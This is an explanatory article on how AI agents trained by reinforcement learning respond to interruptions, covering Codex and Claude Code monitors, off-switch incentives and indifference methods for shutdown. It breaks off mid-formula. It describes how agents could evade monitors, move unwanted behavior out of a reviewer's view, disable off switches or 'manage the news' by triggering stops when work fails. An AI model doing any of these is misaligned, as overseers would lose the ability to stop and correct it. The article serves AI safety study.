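# Interruptions Triggered by an Agent's Own Behavior, and How Agents Learn to Avoid Them

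## What a behavior-triggered interruption is

An interruption is an outside act that halts an AI agent or replaces its actions before it finishes its task. It is behavior-triggered if its probability depends on what the agent does, and the condition that sets it off is called its trigger. For example, a person might take the controls when a robot nears a cliff, or a program might end a coding agent's session after too many refused commands. Other interruptions, such as most power cuts, are exogenous, meaning that no action available to the agent changes their probability.

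The difference matters for any agent that learns from reward. If being stopped reduces the agent's reward, and its choices affect how often it is stopped, training will tend to change those choices. Often the overseer wants this change, but training can also produce an agent that keeps the unwanted behavior and is stopped less often.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as its position in a maze or the files on a computer, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. For a small problem, the policy can be a table with one action for each state. A language model's policy is a large neural network. Training adjusts the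 policy so that the agent collects more reward.

An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to a terminal state, after which no more reward arrives. Its length can depend on the agent. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot conversation, which runs longer or shorter depending on the chatbot's decisions and the user's replies. The return is the total reward of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

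G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route has a slightly higher return.

The discount factor γ can also be read as an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. An agent with γ = 0.95 acts as if it expected the interaction to last about 20 steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore already includes an exogenous interruption with a constant hazard, where the hazard is the probability of a stop at a given step or in a given state. A constant hazard favors quick plans because they spend fewer steps at risk, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one state over another for safety, since the hazard is the same everywhere.

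A value function gives the return a policy can expect from each state. A Q function does the same for each pair of state and action. An agent with accurate Q values can act well by taking the highest-valued action in each state. Many algorithms learn these values from experience. After each step, they move the estimate for the action just taken toward the reward received plus the discounted value of what comes next.

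Sarsa and Q-learning differ in which next action they use to compute the target. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes in the new state, so its target is r + γQ(s′, a′). It learns on-policy, meaning that its estimates reflect the agent's actual behavior, including random exploratory moves and any outside interference with its choices. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, so its target is r + γ max Q(s′, ·). It learns off-policy, because it estimates the value of one policy while the agent follows another.

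### Interruptions the agent can and cannot influence

A user who changes their mind in the middle of a web task is a fair example of an exogenous cause. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) presents a benchmark in which the user adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail while the agent is using a shop, a forum or a map. The researchers let the agent run to the end on the initial request, then replay that run and insert the user's message at 60% of its length, regardless of how well the agent has been doing. The message updates the request without halting the agent, but if the user closed the session for the same reason, that would be a full exogenous interruption.

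*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that produces behavior-triggered interruptions. The monitor is a program that watches an agent's run and decides whether to step in. The paper introduces it with a rule that fires when an agent repeats an earlier action and the resulting tool call (a request to run a program, open a page or the like) fails. An agent stuck in a loop triggers this rule repeatedly, while one that tries something new does not. The monitor learns combinations of such rules from past runs. It keeps a score that rises when the rules fire and falls when they don't, and it intervenes only once the score passes a threshold, so a single firing is not enough. The chance of interruption at any step therefore depends on the whole run so far.

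Some cases are less clear than these. A limit on the number of turns looks exogenous, since the clock runs regardless, but an agent that finishes early never meets it. A user may revise a request because of something in the agent's partial results. In practice, purely exogenous interruptions by people seem to be the minority. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes a breakdown of 500,000 occasions on which people interrupted Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with Claude itself sorting the reasons:

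| Reason for interrupting | Share |
| --- | --- |
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step in person | 7% |
| To change requirements mid-task | 5% |

Only the last row resembles a user simply changing their mind, and the two largest categories depend at least partly on how the agent was working. This dependence seems to grow as users gain experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although they also let the agent run without approving each action far more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

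An interruption can also be random without being exogenous. Suppose a coin flip decides at each step whether an operator halts a robot, so that the hazard is one half in every state and for every action. Then suppose the robot gains access to a wall switch that cuts the operator's signal. The coin is still random, but the hazard is now one half for a policy that leaves the switch alone and zero for a policy that flips it. The off-switch gridworld, a small simulated maze for testing agents, contains a button of this kind. Whether an interruption is exogenous therefore depends on the agent's options as well as on the overseer. An overseer who gives the agent a new tool can turn an exogenous interruption into one that the agent controls, without changing the rule for stopping the agent.

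### The warehouse robot in the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the standard example of how such an interruption affects learning. A robot earns a reward of 0.6 for staying inside a warehouse and sorting boxes, or 1 for going outside and carrying boxes in, because the owners consider that more important. It rains half the time. When it rains on the robot, a person has to shut it down quickly and carry it back inside, and the robot earns nothing for the trip.

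Treating each trip as a single choice simplifies their diagram slightly. Without the shutdowns, carrying earns 1 and sorting earns 0.6. With shutdowns on half the trips, carrying earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting, so a robot that learns from this experience learns to stay indoors.

The robot has no influence over the weather, but the interruption is still behavior-triggered because the robot is shut down only when it has gone out. Nobody disapproved of its going out, and the people had set the rewards to encourage carrying. They stepped in to deal with the rain, but their interventions taught the robot to give up the more valuable job.

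Orseau and Armstrong argue that the problem arises because the robot experiences shutdowns as part of the task, while its designers regard them as external to it. This can also bias an agent toward seeking interruptions rather than avoiding them. They want agents to be safely interruptible, meaning that an agent still learns the policy that would be best if no one ever interrupted it again. Their framework covers various triggers, including automatic detection of a robot at the edge of a cliff and a signal that an operator sends by remote control.

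### Monitors that stop agents today

Behavior-triggered interruption has since become an ordinary feature of commercial software. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it may act freely. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, such as to reach a blocked network address, a separate reviewer agent can decide in place of the user whether to allow it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the system aborts the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 denials within the last 50 reviews. Any other review outcome resets the count of consecutive denials. An agent could therefore avoid the first limit by making a harmless request after every second denial, but it would still reach the second limit.

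Claude Code similarly uses a classifier, a second model that checks the agent's riskier actions and allows or blocks each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that this arrangement became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, return the session to manual approval, so the agent pauses for a person to approve its actions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, an unattended run that can't ask for permission continues without the blocked action after reaching the limit.

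Research on monitors increasingly addresses when to interrupt an agent. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that decides before each proposed action whether the agent may continue, should ask for clarification, or must stop. The training data mark three points in every unsafe run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which a stop still prevents the harm. The monitor earns credit for letting the agent continue before the first point, but at the last point it earns credit only for stopping.

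None of these triggers exactly matches the behavior that the overseer wants to prevent. In a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89%, while paid human testers approving commands by hand blocked 13.6%. On a set of software repair tasks, the monitor that Chen and colleagues trained cut the text the agent processed by about a third, but it also intervened in 13.64% of the runs that needed no intervention. Because a trigger can miss harmful actions and stop harmless ones, training on the stops would teach the agent about the trigger, and about the harm only as far as the two overlap.

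An agent stopped during everyday use may read the reason for a denial and adjust within the same session, but the stop does not by itself change the agent's policy. Learned avoidance, a lasting change that makes interruptions less likely, requires someone to train the agent on the runs.

### Three ways to avoid a stop

A policy can lower its chance of interruption by omitting the action that triggers it, avoiding monitored states or channels, or disabling the interruption mechanism.

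The overseer often wants the agent to leave out the act that sets off the trigger, since the trigger usually exists to prevent that act. After a denial, OpenAI's system instructs Codex to continue only with a materially safer alternative, or else to stop and ask the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex goes on to find an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer considered 720 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer path after 4 of those denials and stopped for the user after 3. The warehouse robot is an exception. It also leaves out the act that leads to a stop, but this makes it a worse robot, because the act was useful and only happened to coincide with the trigger.

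An agent can evade the monitor by continuing the objectionable behavior where nothing will react to it. OpenAI's instructions after a denial explicitly forbid workarounds and indirect execution toward the same outcome. Evasion is still possible because the reviewer only evaluates requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intent could write a request that looks benign, or act inside the sandbox where the reviewer never sees it. They watch for attempts to game the reviewer, and they cite the automatic stop after repeated denials as a way to make such attempts less likely. A count of interruptions can't reveal evasion by itself, because it falls whether the agent stops the behavior or moves it out of the monitor's view.

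Orseau and Armstrong warn at the start of their paper that an agent could learn to disable its own red button, the mechanism for interrupting it. Some current systems guard against versions of this. By default, Anthropic's classifier blocks Claude Code from operating its own interface by sending keystrokes to its terminal window, which counts as the agent changing its own permissions or oversight. It also blocks the agent from writing to its session transcripts and from launching another agent that runs with neither human approval nor a sandbox.

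No overseer wants an agent to disable its off switch, even when a particular stop was a mistake. The switch also protects against errors that nobody has foreseen, including errors in the reward itself, and an agent that disables it to escape one bad interruption removes that protection. It is better for the overseer to correct mistaken stops by changing the rule or granting an exception. Codex, for example, lets a user approve a denied action for a single retry, which the reviewer still checks.

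## How the trigger changes which behavior pays best

An interruption can change which policy has the highest return even without an added penalty, because a stopped agent loses the reward it would have collected in the rest of the episode.

### The return of an agent that may be stopped

Let h(s) be the hazard in state s, here the probability that the overseer stops the agent in s before it can move on. If the policy takes the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its expected return is

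V = r₀ + γ(1 − h(s₀))r₁ + γ²(1 − h(s₀))(1 − h(s₁))r₂ + …

Each reward after the first now has two weights. One is a power of γ, the ordinary discount for later rewards. The other is the probability that the agent is still running when the reward arrives, which is the product of the factors 1 − h(s) for each state the agent has already left. The sum of the weighted rewards is the survival-weighted return. If the environment or the policy is random, V is the average of this sum over the possible paths.

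The value of a state also follows directly from the value of the next one:

V(s) = r + γ(1 − h(s))V(s′)

In this form, a hazard acts as a discount factor that varies from state to state. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same equation to train simulated humanoids to walk within limits on force and muscle use, but also scales down the reward of the step that breaks a limit. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) represents the ordinary end of an episode as a transition with a discount of 0, which is what a hazard of 1 produces.

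Many monitors react to more than the current state. Codex, for example, ends a turn when the count of denials reaches a limit. The formula still holds if the state includes that count. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies an overseer who adds up hidden costs of the agent's actions and becomes more likely to stop it as the total rises. The paper shows that an agent which knows the running total needs nothing else from its history to act optimally. Costs can also be negative, so good behavior can offset earlier mistakes. An agent could therefore keep an unwanted behavior and make up for it with acts that the overseer likes.

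If the hazard h is the same everywhere, the weight on the reward at step t becomes [γ(1 − h)]ᵗ, so the hazard only lowers the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − h). With γ = 0.95 and a 5% hazard, the agent's values equal those of an uninterrupted agent with a discount factor of 0.9025.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) extends this to a hazard of unknown size, drawn anew for each episode. The weight the agent gives a reward then falls steeply with delay at first and more slowly later, which changes how it trades early rewards against late ones. But the hazard must differ between states for the agent to rank routes by how closely they are watched.

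### Two routes to the same reward

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.95 can reach a reward of 10 by a short route of 4 steps or a long route of 6. Without interruption, the short route is worth 10 × 0.95⁴ = 8.15 and the long route is worth 10 × 0.95⁶ = 7.35.

| Interruption | Short route | Long route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.15 | 7.35 |
| 5% hazard at every step | 6.63 | 5.40 |
| 30% hazard in one cell of the short route | 5.70 | 7.35 |

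A constant chance of interruption lowers the value of both routes but doesn't change which is higher. The watched cell lowers the value of the short route by 30% and doesn't affect the long route, so the long route then has the higher value.

The detour becomes the better route at a fairly low hazard. The two routes are equally good when 1 − h = 0.95², which gives h = 9.75%. This threshold depends on the discount factor but not on the size of the reward, which cancels out. For a more patient agent with γ = 0.99, two extra steps reduce the discounted reward by only about 2%, so the detour is better whenever the hazard in the watched cell exceeds that.

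These numbers don't measure what the agent does on either route. If the cell is a busy walkway and the long route avoids people, the overseer gets the result it wanted. If the agent does the same harmful thing on the long route, where nobody is watching, its return is still 7.35, so training on the return favors both detours equally.

A hazard also differs from a fixed penalty because it takes a share of whatever the agent can still earn. For example, an agent with no discounting might be able to earn 10 from safe work and another 2 from an act that carries a 30% hazard, with the 2 arriving only if the agent survives. Doing the act first puts all 12 at risk and yields 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 on average, less than the 10 from safe work alone. Doing it last yields 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 11.4 on average. The trigger deters the act at the start of the episode but not at the end, so training would teach the agent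 to postpone it.

The rule that turns violations into a hazard can also remove the incentive to respect some constraints. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a training method in which the hazard at each step depends only on the most severely violated constraint. A robot that is already breaking one limit badly therefore gains nothing at that step by respecting the others.

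### Random interruptions favor quick results

The constant hazard kept the order of the two routes because both led to the same reward. It can reverse a choice between different rewards. Compare 8 after 2 steps with 10 after 5 steps, again with γ = 0.95:

| Interruption | 8 after 2 steps | 10 after 5 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.22 | 7.74 |
| 5% hazard at every step | 6.52 | 5.99 |

A constant hazard above about 2.3% makes the smaller, quicker reward the better choice. Interruptions therefore make the agent impatient even when its behavior doesn't trigger them.

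Impatience does reduce the number of interruptions. If the chance of a stop is 5% per step, the chance of a stop before the reward arrives is about 10% for the two-step plan and 23% for the five-step plan. An event is unriggable if its probability is the same under every policy. So "the agent is stopped before it finishes" is not unriggable, even when no action changes the chance of a stop at any step.

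Such impatience can lower the quality of the work. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a discount that reduced the reward for a correct answer the longer the model reasoned. The models reasoned more briefly on mathematics problems and were as accurate as models trained without the discount. But Ayoub and colleagues also prove that a discount factor too far below 1 can favor a quicker policy that succeeds less often.

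To put numbers on their example, suppose one policy always succeeds, taking three or four steps with equal probability, and another succeeds 90% of the time in two steps. Without discounting, the reliable policy is better. With an effective discount factor of 0.93, the quick one is slightly better. A random 7% chance of interruption at each step has exactly this effect when the discount factor γ is 1.

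Language models are usually trained with γ set to 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). In such training, a hazard that entered the return would be the only source of discounting. The effect should matter most for agents that work over many turns. *ProCredit* (2026) calls the penalty for delay a "length tax", since each unproductive turn postpones every later reward. It reports that discounting shortened agents' runs on tasks in all three difficulty groups it examined.

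Random interruptions can be harmless if the learning algorithm leaves them out of its value estimates. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) sent agents back to the start at random moments, regardless of state or action, and made no value update for the jump. When values were stored in a table, the resets left the best policy unchanged and affected only which experiences the agents gathered.

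### When disabling the mechanism pays

The comparison between the two routes is a special case of a general condition. Let p be the probability of interruption if the agent leaves the mechanism alone, L the return it loses when the interruption comes, and c the return it gives up in order to disable the mechanism, for example by taking extra steps. Leaving the mechanism alone costs pL on average. Disabling it costs c. Disabling therefore pays when

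pL > c

If the agent can only lower the probability from p to q, the condition becomes (p − q)L > c. In the route example, suppose a switch that turns off the monitor adds two steps to the short route. Those steps reduce the expected return by about 0.8, while the 30% hazard reduces it by about 2.4, so the agent does better by flipping the switch. In the off-switch grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the 50% interruption probability is also above the break-even point, so an agent that uses the button gets the highest return.

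The condition also applies to interruptions that don't end the episode. Orseau and Armstrong give a small example with γ = 0.5 where an agent can stay in one state for 0.9 per step or move to another and earn 1 per step. In the second state, an interruption forces the agent to take an action worth 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. With an interruption probability of at least one half, moving is worth less than 1.75, so the policy with the highest return never enters the state where interruptions happen.

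The loss L grows with the agent's patience. An agent that receives a reward of 1 per step indefinitely has a future worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If there is a single 5% chance of permanent shutdown, the first agent gains by sacrificing up to 1 unit of reward to prevent it, and the second by sacrificing up to 5. Thornley (2024) proves more generally, in *The Shutdown Problem*, that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate its shutdown button.

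One of Thornley's theorems covers an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely, all without giving anything up. Under six assumptions about its preferences, the agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and reliably cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the outcomes of the three options and attaches no value to having left the button alone.

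Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how much this implies about catastrophic risk. Thorstad distinguishes what an agent prefers unconditionally from what it prefers given a request, using the example of a dog that would rather eat something it has found but drops it when asked. This is a fair objection to treating the theorem as a prediction about every capable agent. It is less reassuring about training on the survival-weighted return, which has no term for compliance. Someone would have to add one, or the agent would have to become disposed to comply in some other way.

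In some cases, a robot also does better by keeping its off switch. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to a person, and the robot can't tell which. Acting anyway is worth 1 on average. If the person stops the robot exactly when the action is bad, the average rises to 5. The switch is valuable because the person's decision depends on the action's value. A random failure that stopped the robot equally often would lower the average to 0.5. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) proves that a robot in this position never has an incentive to disable the switch if the person chooses rationally.

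The argument assumes that the return includes the harm. If the training reward is 10 whether or not the action hurts anyone, the same stops halve the return from 10 to 5, and the agent gains by disabling the switch whenever doing so reduces the return by less than 5. A behavior-triggered stop then gives the agent an incentive to resist because it interrupts behavior that the reward favors.

### When an agent would seek interruption

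The loss L can also be negative, meaning the agent gains from being stopped. This happens when it expects a negative return from the rest of the episode and a stop gives it 0. For example, a designer might set a reward of −1 per step to encourage speed and 10 for reaching the goal. Ignoring discounting, an agent 12 steps from the goal would get a return of −2 by continuing to the goal, so it does better by walking into the trigger.

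Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that with non-negative rewards, an idealized agent that knows its environment exactly avoids any action that leads to certain termination, provided that some other action has positive value. They also prove that with negative rewards, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward, which moves the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], is enough to make the agent seek termination instead of avoiding it. In a task of fixed length, the same subtraction would lower every policy's return equally, so it wouldn't change which policy is best.

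Milosevic and colleagues show mathematically that adding a fixed amount to every reward adds a term proportional to the probability of survival. A designer who raises all rewards to make training more convenient therefore also strengthens the agent's incentive to avoid being stopped.

Mistakes in software can produce the same bias. Many implementations of imitation learning, in which an agent learns a reward from demonstrations, wrongly give terminal states a value of zero. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two small tests for this mistake. In both, the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased toward ending early does well with −1 and badly with +1.

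*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses creating this incentive on purpose. The AI's primary goal would be to shut itself down, with useful work as a secondary goal. A deliberately weak sandbox would separate it from the off switch, so that any dangerous capability would also let it reach the switch. Conitzer acknowledges serious difficulties. For example, the AI might change the world to make its shutdown more certain, or people might strengthen the inner sandbox after each shutdown.

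### How trial and error finds the detour

An agent can respond to these incentives without knowing that an overseer exists. Suppose it tries both routes many times. The short route yields a discounted reward of 8.15 in about 70% of attempts and nothing in the rest, so the agent's estimate of its value settles near 5.70. The long route yields 7.35 every time. An algorithm that favors the higher estimate will choose the long route, and would do the same if a trapdoor had caused the losses. Martin and colleagues similarly argue that an agent can act effectively to avoid termination without explicitly representing it.

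Even a stop that only sends the agent back to the beginning can have this effect. Conitzer cites a study of game-playing agents trained to seek novelty. The agents learned to avoid dying, even though death only restarted the game, because the opening had become too familiar to offer much reward.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested learning from stops in a driving game where the agent earned reward by overtaking other cars. A simulated passenger disliked the coins on the road and became more likely to end the drive as the agent collected them. The agent could see the coins but could learn that they mattered only from the stops. A standard algorithm reached an average reward of 5.3, and adding a fixed penalty for each stop raised this to 5.9. An agent that estimated how much its behavior raised the chance of a stop, and used those estimates to adjust how heavily it discounted future reward,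 reached 8.7. In a second version, the passenger was a model trained on 512 stops chosen by five people, and the scores were 4.9, 7.4 and 8.3. An agent can therefore learn what an overseer dislikes from stops alone, but stops are a sparse signal, and an agent learns more from them if it models the chance of being stopped.

Other researchers use learned avoidance as a training tool. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot in simulation by cutting off future reward with a probability that grew with the size of each violation, such as excessive torque in a joint. The resulting policy broke the torque limits 0.5% of the time on flat ground. When the researchers instead cut off all future reward at any violation, the robot earned an average reward of 0. With dozens of limits, an untrained robot breaks one almost immediately and then gets no information about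 which movements would have been better.

An agent can only learn to avoid interruptions in ways it has tried. If it has never taken a longer route that avoids an interruption, it has no estimate of that route's return and may keep taking the short route and being stopped. A switch that takes six particular moves to reach is even harder to find, since an agent picking at random among four directions makes those moves in order about once in 4,096 attempts. Even if disabling a monitor would bring a high return, that return has no effect on training until the agent disables the monitor in some run.

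The same limit can make the agent keep avoiding the watched cell after the monitor is gone. Once the agent has settled on the detour and stopped exploring, it gathers no new evidence about that cell. If the overseer then removes the monitor, the short route is again worth 8.15, but the agent's estimate stays near 5.70, so it keeps taking the detour.

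## What indifference methods assume about the interrupting event

Indifference methods are meant to reduce L, the return an agent loses when interrupted, to zero. The designer adjusts the reward so that an interrupted agent receives as much as it would have by continuing, so it gains nothing by changing the probability of interruption. Whether this works depends on how much control the agent has over the event, which makes interruptions triggered by its own behavior harder to handle.

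### Compensating the agent for a stop

The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a hypothetical AI whose goals people can't fully understand. The AI has explosives attached to it, and a person holds the detonator. Ordinarily, such an AI would have a reason to seize the detonator before misbehaving. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would leave the detonator alone, since seizing it would only add a step that could fail. The designers can arrange this without understanding the AI's goals by adding a correction to its utility function, the rule that scores every possible future.

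Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out what happens when the compensation is wrong. They proved that an agent paid too little for shutting down will accept some cost to prevent a shutdown, and that one paid too much will accept some cost to bring it about. To see why, suppose that continuing is worth 10 and the agent can choose between two actions, which trigger a stop with probability 0.1 and 0.6:

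| Reward for being stopped | Action with a 0.1 chance of a stop | Action with a 0.6 chance of a stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 10.5 | 13 |

Only a compensating reward of exactly 10 makes the agent indifferent. It avoids the trigger if the reward is 0 and seeks it out if the reward is 15. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent offered too large a reward, if it can't reach its own shutdown button, might do harm on purpose so that people press the button.

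The compensatory reward can be somewhat inexact if the agent loses value by influencing the stop. Suppose the action with the 0.1 chance of a stop also lowers the value of continuing from 10 to 9. The agent then prefers that action only if the compensatory reward is below 8.2, so a reward of 9 would not lead the agent to choose it. The less value the agent loses by influencing the stop, the more exact the compensatory reward has to be.

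The right payment also changes as the episode goes on. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery has more to lose from a shutdown, so the old payment is too small. Soares and colleagues therefore let the correction depend on the action a that the agent has taken:

f(a) = E[value of continuing | no stop, a] − E[value of shutting down | stop, a]

The first term gives the agent the reward it would have received without the stop. The second removes any value the agent gets from the shutdown, so it doesn't gain from being stopped.

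Estimating the compensating reward at the wrong moment can leave part of the incentive to avoid interruption in place. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which concerns robots that learn a person's goals while working for that person, considers a compensating reward equal to what the robot expects to receive once it has reached the state with the shutdown button. This amount leaves out what the robot could have received on a route that avoids the button, so the robot may still gain by steering around that state. The paper suggests using the reward that the robot expects if it avoids shutdown.

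### Riggable and unriggable events

Armstrong's original proposal attached the compensation to a chance event, preferably a quantum measurement, so that the event's probability would stay constant. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a shutdown signal that travels along a wire and passes through a random gate, which blocks it only very rarely. The designer sets the utility of a shutdown equal to the utility of the same situation with the signal blocked. The agent may be able to influence whether anyone presses the button, but it cannot influence the gate, and a press no longer lowers its utility.

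*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) formally defines such events. It represents an event X by an indicator variable I_X, which assigns to every complete history (the full record of an episode's actions and observations) the probability that X happened in that history. For the event "the overseer stopped the agent", I_X is normally 1 for histories with a stop and 0 for the rest. Values in between cover events that the record doesn't settle, such as a hidden coin landing heads.

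For a policy π and a partial history h, the average of I_X over all the ways the episode might continue is the probability of X, written I_X^π(h). The event is unriggable if

I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h)

for every history h and every pair of policies π and π′. If any policy can change the probability from any point onward, the event is riggable. A behavior-triggered interruption is riggable by definition. In the example with the two actions, its probability is 0.1 or 0.6 depending on what the agent does.

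The simplest use of these definitions is a compound reward, which pays differently depending on an event:

R = I_X R₁ + (1 − I_X) R₀

The agent receives reward R₁ if the interrupting event X happens and R₀ if it doesn't. Armstrong and O'Rourke require X to be unriggable in this setup, meaning that the agent's actions can't change X's probability. Otherwise the agent has a reason to bring about whichever case gives it more reward.

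### The robot that gave everyone a wristband

The running example is a robot at a concert venue that sells alcohol. At the door, the robot can give an attendee an "18 and over" wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID and act on the result. Later it serves drinks at the bar. Half the attendees are adults, and an attendee looks the right age with probability 2/3.

The robot loses 1 for asking for ID, since the venue doesn't want to bother people. If the robot doesn't ask, there is a 1% chance that a human checks the attendee's ID, corrects any mistake and penalizes the robot by 1 for it. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one. The bar reward is therefore a compound reward that depends on the wristband.

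The robot behaves well when it is rewarded for only one job. If it is rewarded only for its work at the door, it gives wristbands to people who look old enough. If it is rewarded only for its work at the bar, it serves people who wear them. A robot rewarded for both jobs gives everyone a wristband, because it can later sell to anyone wearing one.

With honest wristbands, the robot expects to lose 1/300 in penalties and sell a drink half the time, so its expected total is 149/300, or about 0.50. If it gives everyone a wristband, a human catches a mistake with probability 1/200, and the robot then loses 1 and the sale. Otherwise it earns 1, so its expected total is 99/100. With the other figures unchanged, the penalty would have to rise from 1 to 249 before the robot did better by asking young-looking attendees for ID.

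The venue meant the wristband to show the attendee's age. Because the robot could rig it, the wristband instead reflected the robot's interest in selling drinks.

### Acting as if the event could not happen

Designers may also want an agent to behave as if some event Z, such as a shutdown, will never happen, without giving it false beliefs. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief. Their Theorem 13 shows that, when Z is unriggable, designers can achieve this by giving the agent its usual reward R if Z doesn't happen and a constant c if it does.

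The proof compares two agents. One is certain that Z won't happen, so it ignores all histories that contain Z and averages R over the rest. Call this average D(π). The other agent has correct beliefs and receives the modified reward. If q is the probability of Z, its expected return is

V(π) = qc + (1 − q)D(π)

Because Z is unriggable, q is the same for every policy. The term qc therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return, and the factor 1 − q scales every D(π) equally. Neither changes which policy is best, so the two agents behave alike, whatever the size of c. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare this to a bet on a coin by someone who receives a fixed amount whenever it lands heads. That person will bet on tails at any odds, because the bet doesn't change what they receive if it lands heads.

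If Z is riggable, its probability depends on the policy:

V(π) = q(π)c + (1 − q(π))D(π)

The proof fails at the step that treats q as a constant. The term for the interrupted case, q(π)c, now varies with the policy, and so does the weight on D(π). The agent can raise its return by changing the probability of Z, and the value of c determines whether it gains by making Z more likely or less likely.

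For example, suppose a cautious policy earns 10 if nobody stops it and has a 0.1 chance of being stopped, while a bold policy earns 12 and has a 0.6 chance. An agent that believed it would never be stopped would choose the bold policy. With c = 0, the modified reward makes the cautious policy worth 9 and the bold one 4.8, so the agent avoids the trigger. The bold policy becomes better only when c exceeds 8.4. If both policies had the same chance of being stopped, the bold one would be better for every value of c.

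The theorem does apply to the wristband robot if the designer picks a different event. Let Z be "no human checks this attendee's ID", which the robot can't influence. If the rewards count only when a human checks, the robot acts as if there were always a check, even though the venue checks only 1% of attendees. It therefore gives wristbands to the people who look old enough.

### Why exact compensation can still fail

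The correction by Soares and colleagues in effect replaces the constant c with the correct compensating reward for each action. Setting c equal to D(π) in the formula gives V(π) = D(π), so the agent's return no longer depends on the probability of a stop, even if the agent can change that probability. But D(π) is an average over the cases without a stop, and an agent that controls the trigger can choose which cases those are.

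Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the correction credits the agent with 10 whichever way the coin lands. They call this "managing the news" and point out that it could lead an agent to take wild gambles and have itself shut down whenever the gambles fail.

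An agent whose own behavior can trigger interruptions already has the equivalent of the arm. A coding agent could submit careless work and, if the tests failed, issue forbidden commands until the monitor ended the session. The correction would credit the agent with the value of the sessions that continued, which are the ones where the tests passed.

An unriggable event doesn't rule this out either, because an agent can change the circumstances in which an event happens without changing its probability. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) gives an example from chess. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and normally the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the reward for a white win with the reward for a black win, so that it earns a reward if its side loses. Each reward still has probability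 1/2, so the process is unriggable, but the agent gains by swapping because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

They therefore define a stronger property, calling a process uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. Armstrong's gate meets this standard if it is independent of everything the agent does. Even then, the agent behaves as if the gate will always block the signal, and Soares and colleagues note that acting on what amounts to a false belief leads to bad gambles. The agent would, for instance, bet heavily on the signal not getting through.

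### Repairs for riggable events

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer three methods for cases where the event that matters is riggable.

A policy counterfactual replaces the event X with the event Y that X would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy π₀. After a history h, the probability of Y is

I_Y(h) = Σ P(s | h) · P(X | s, π₀)

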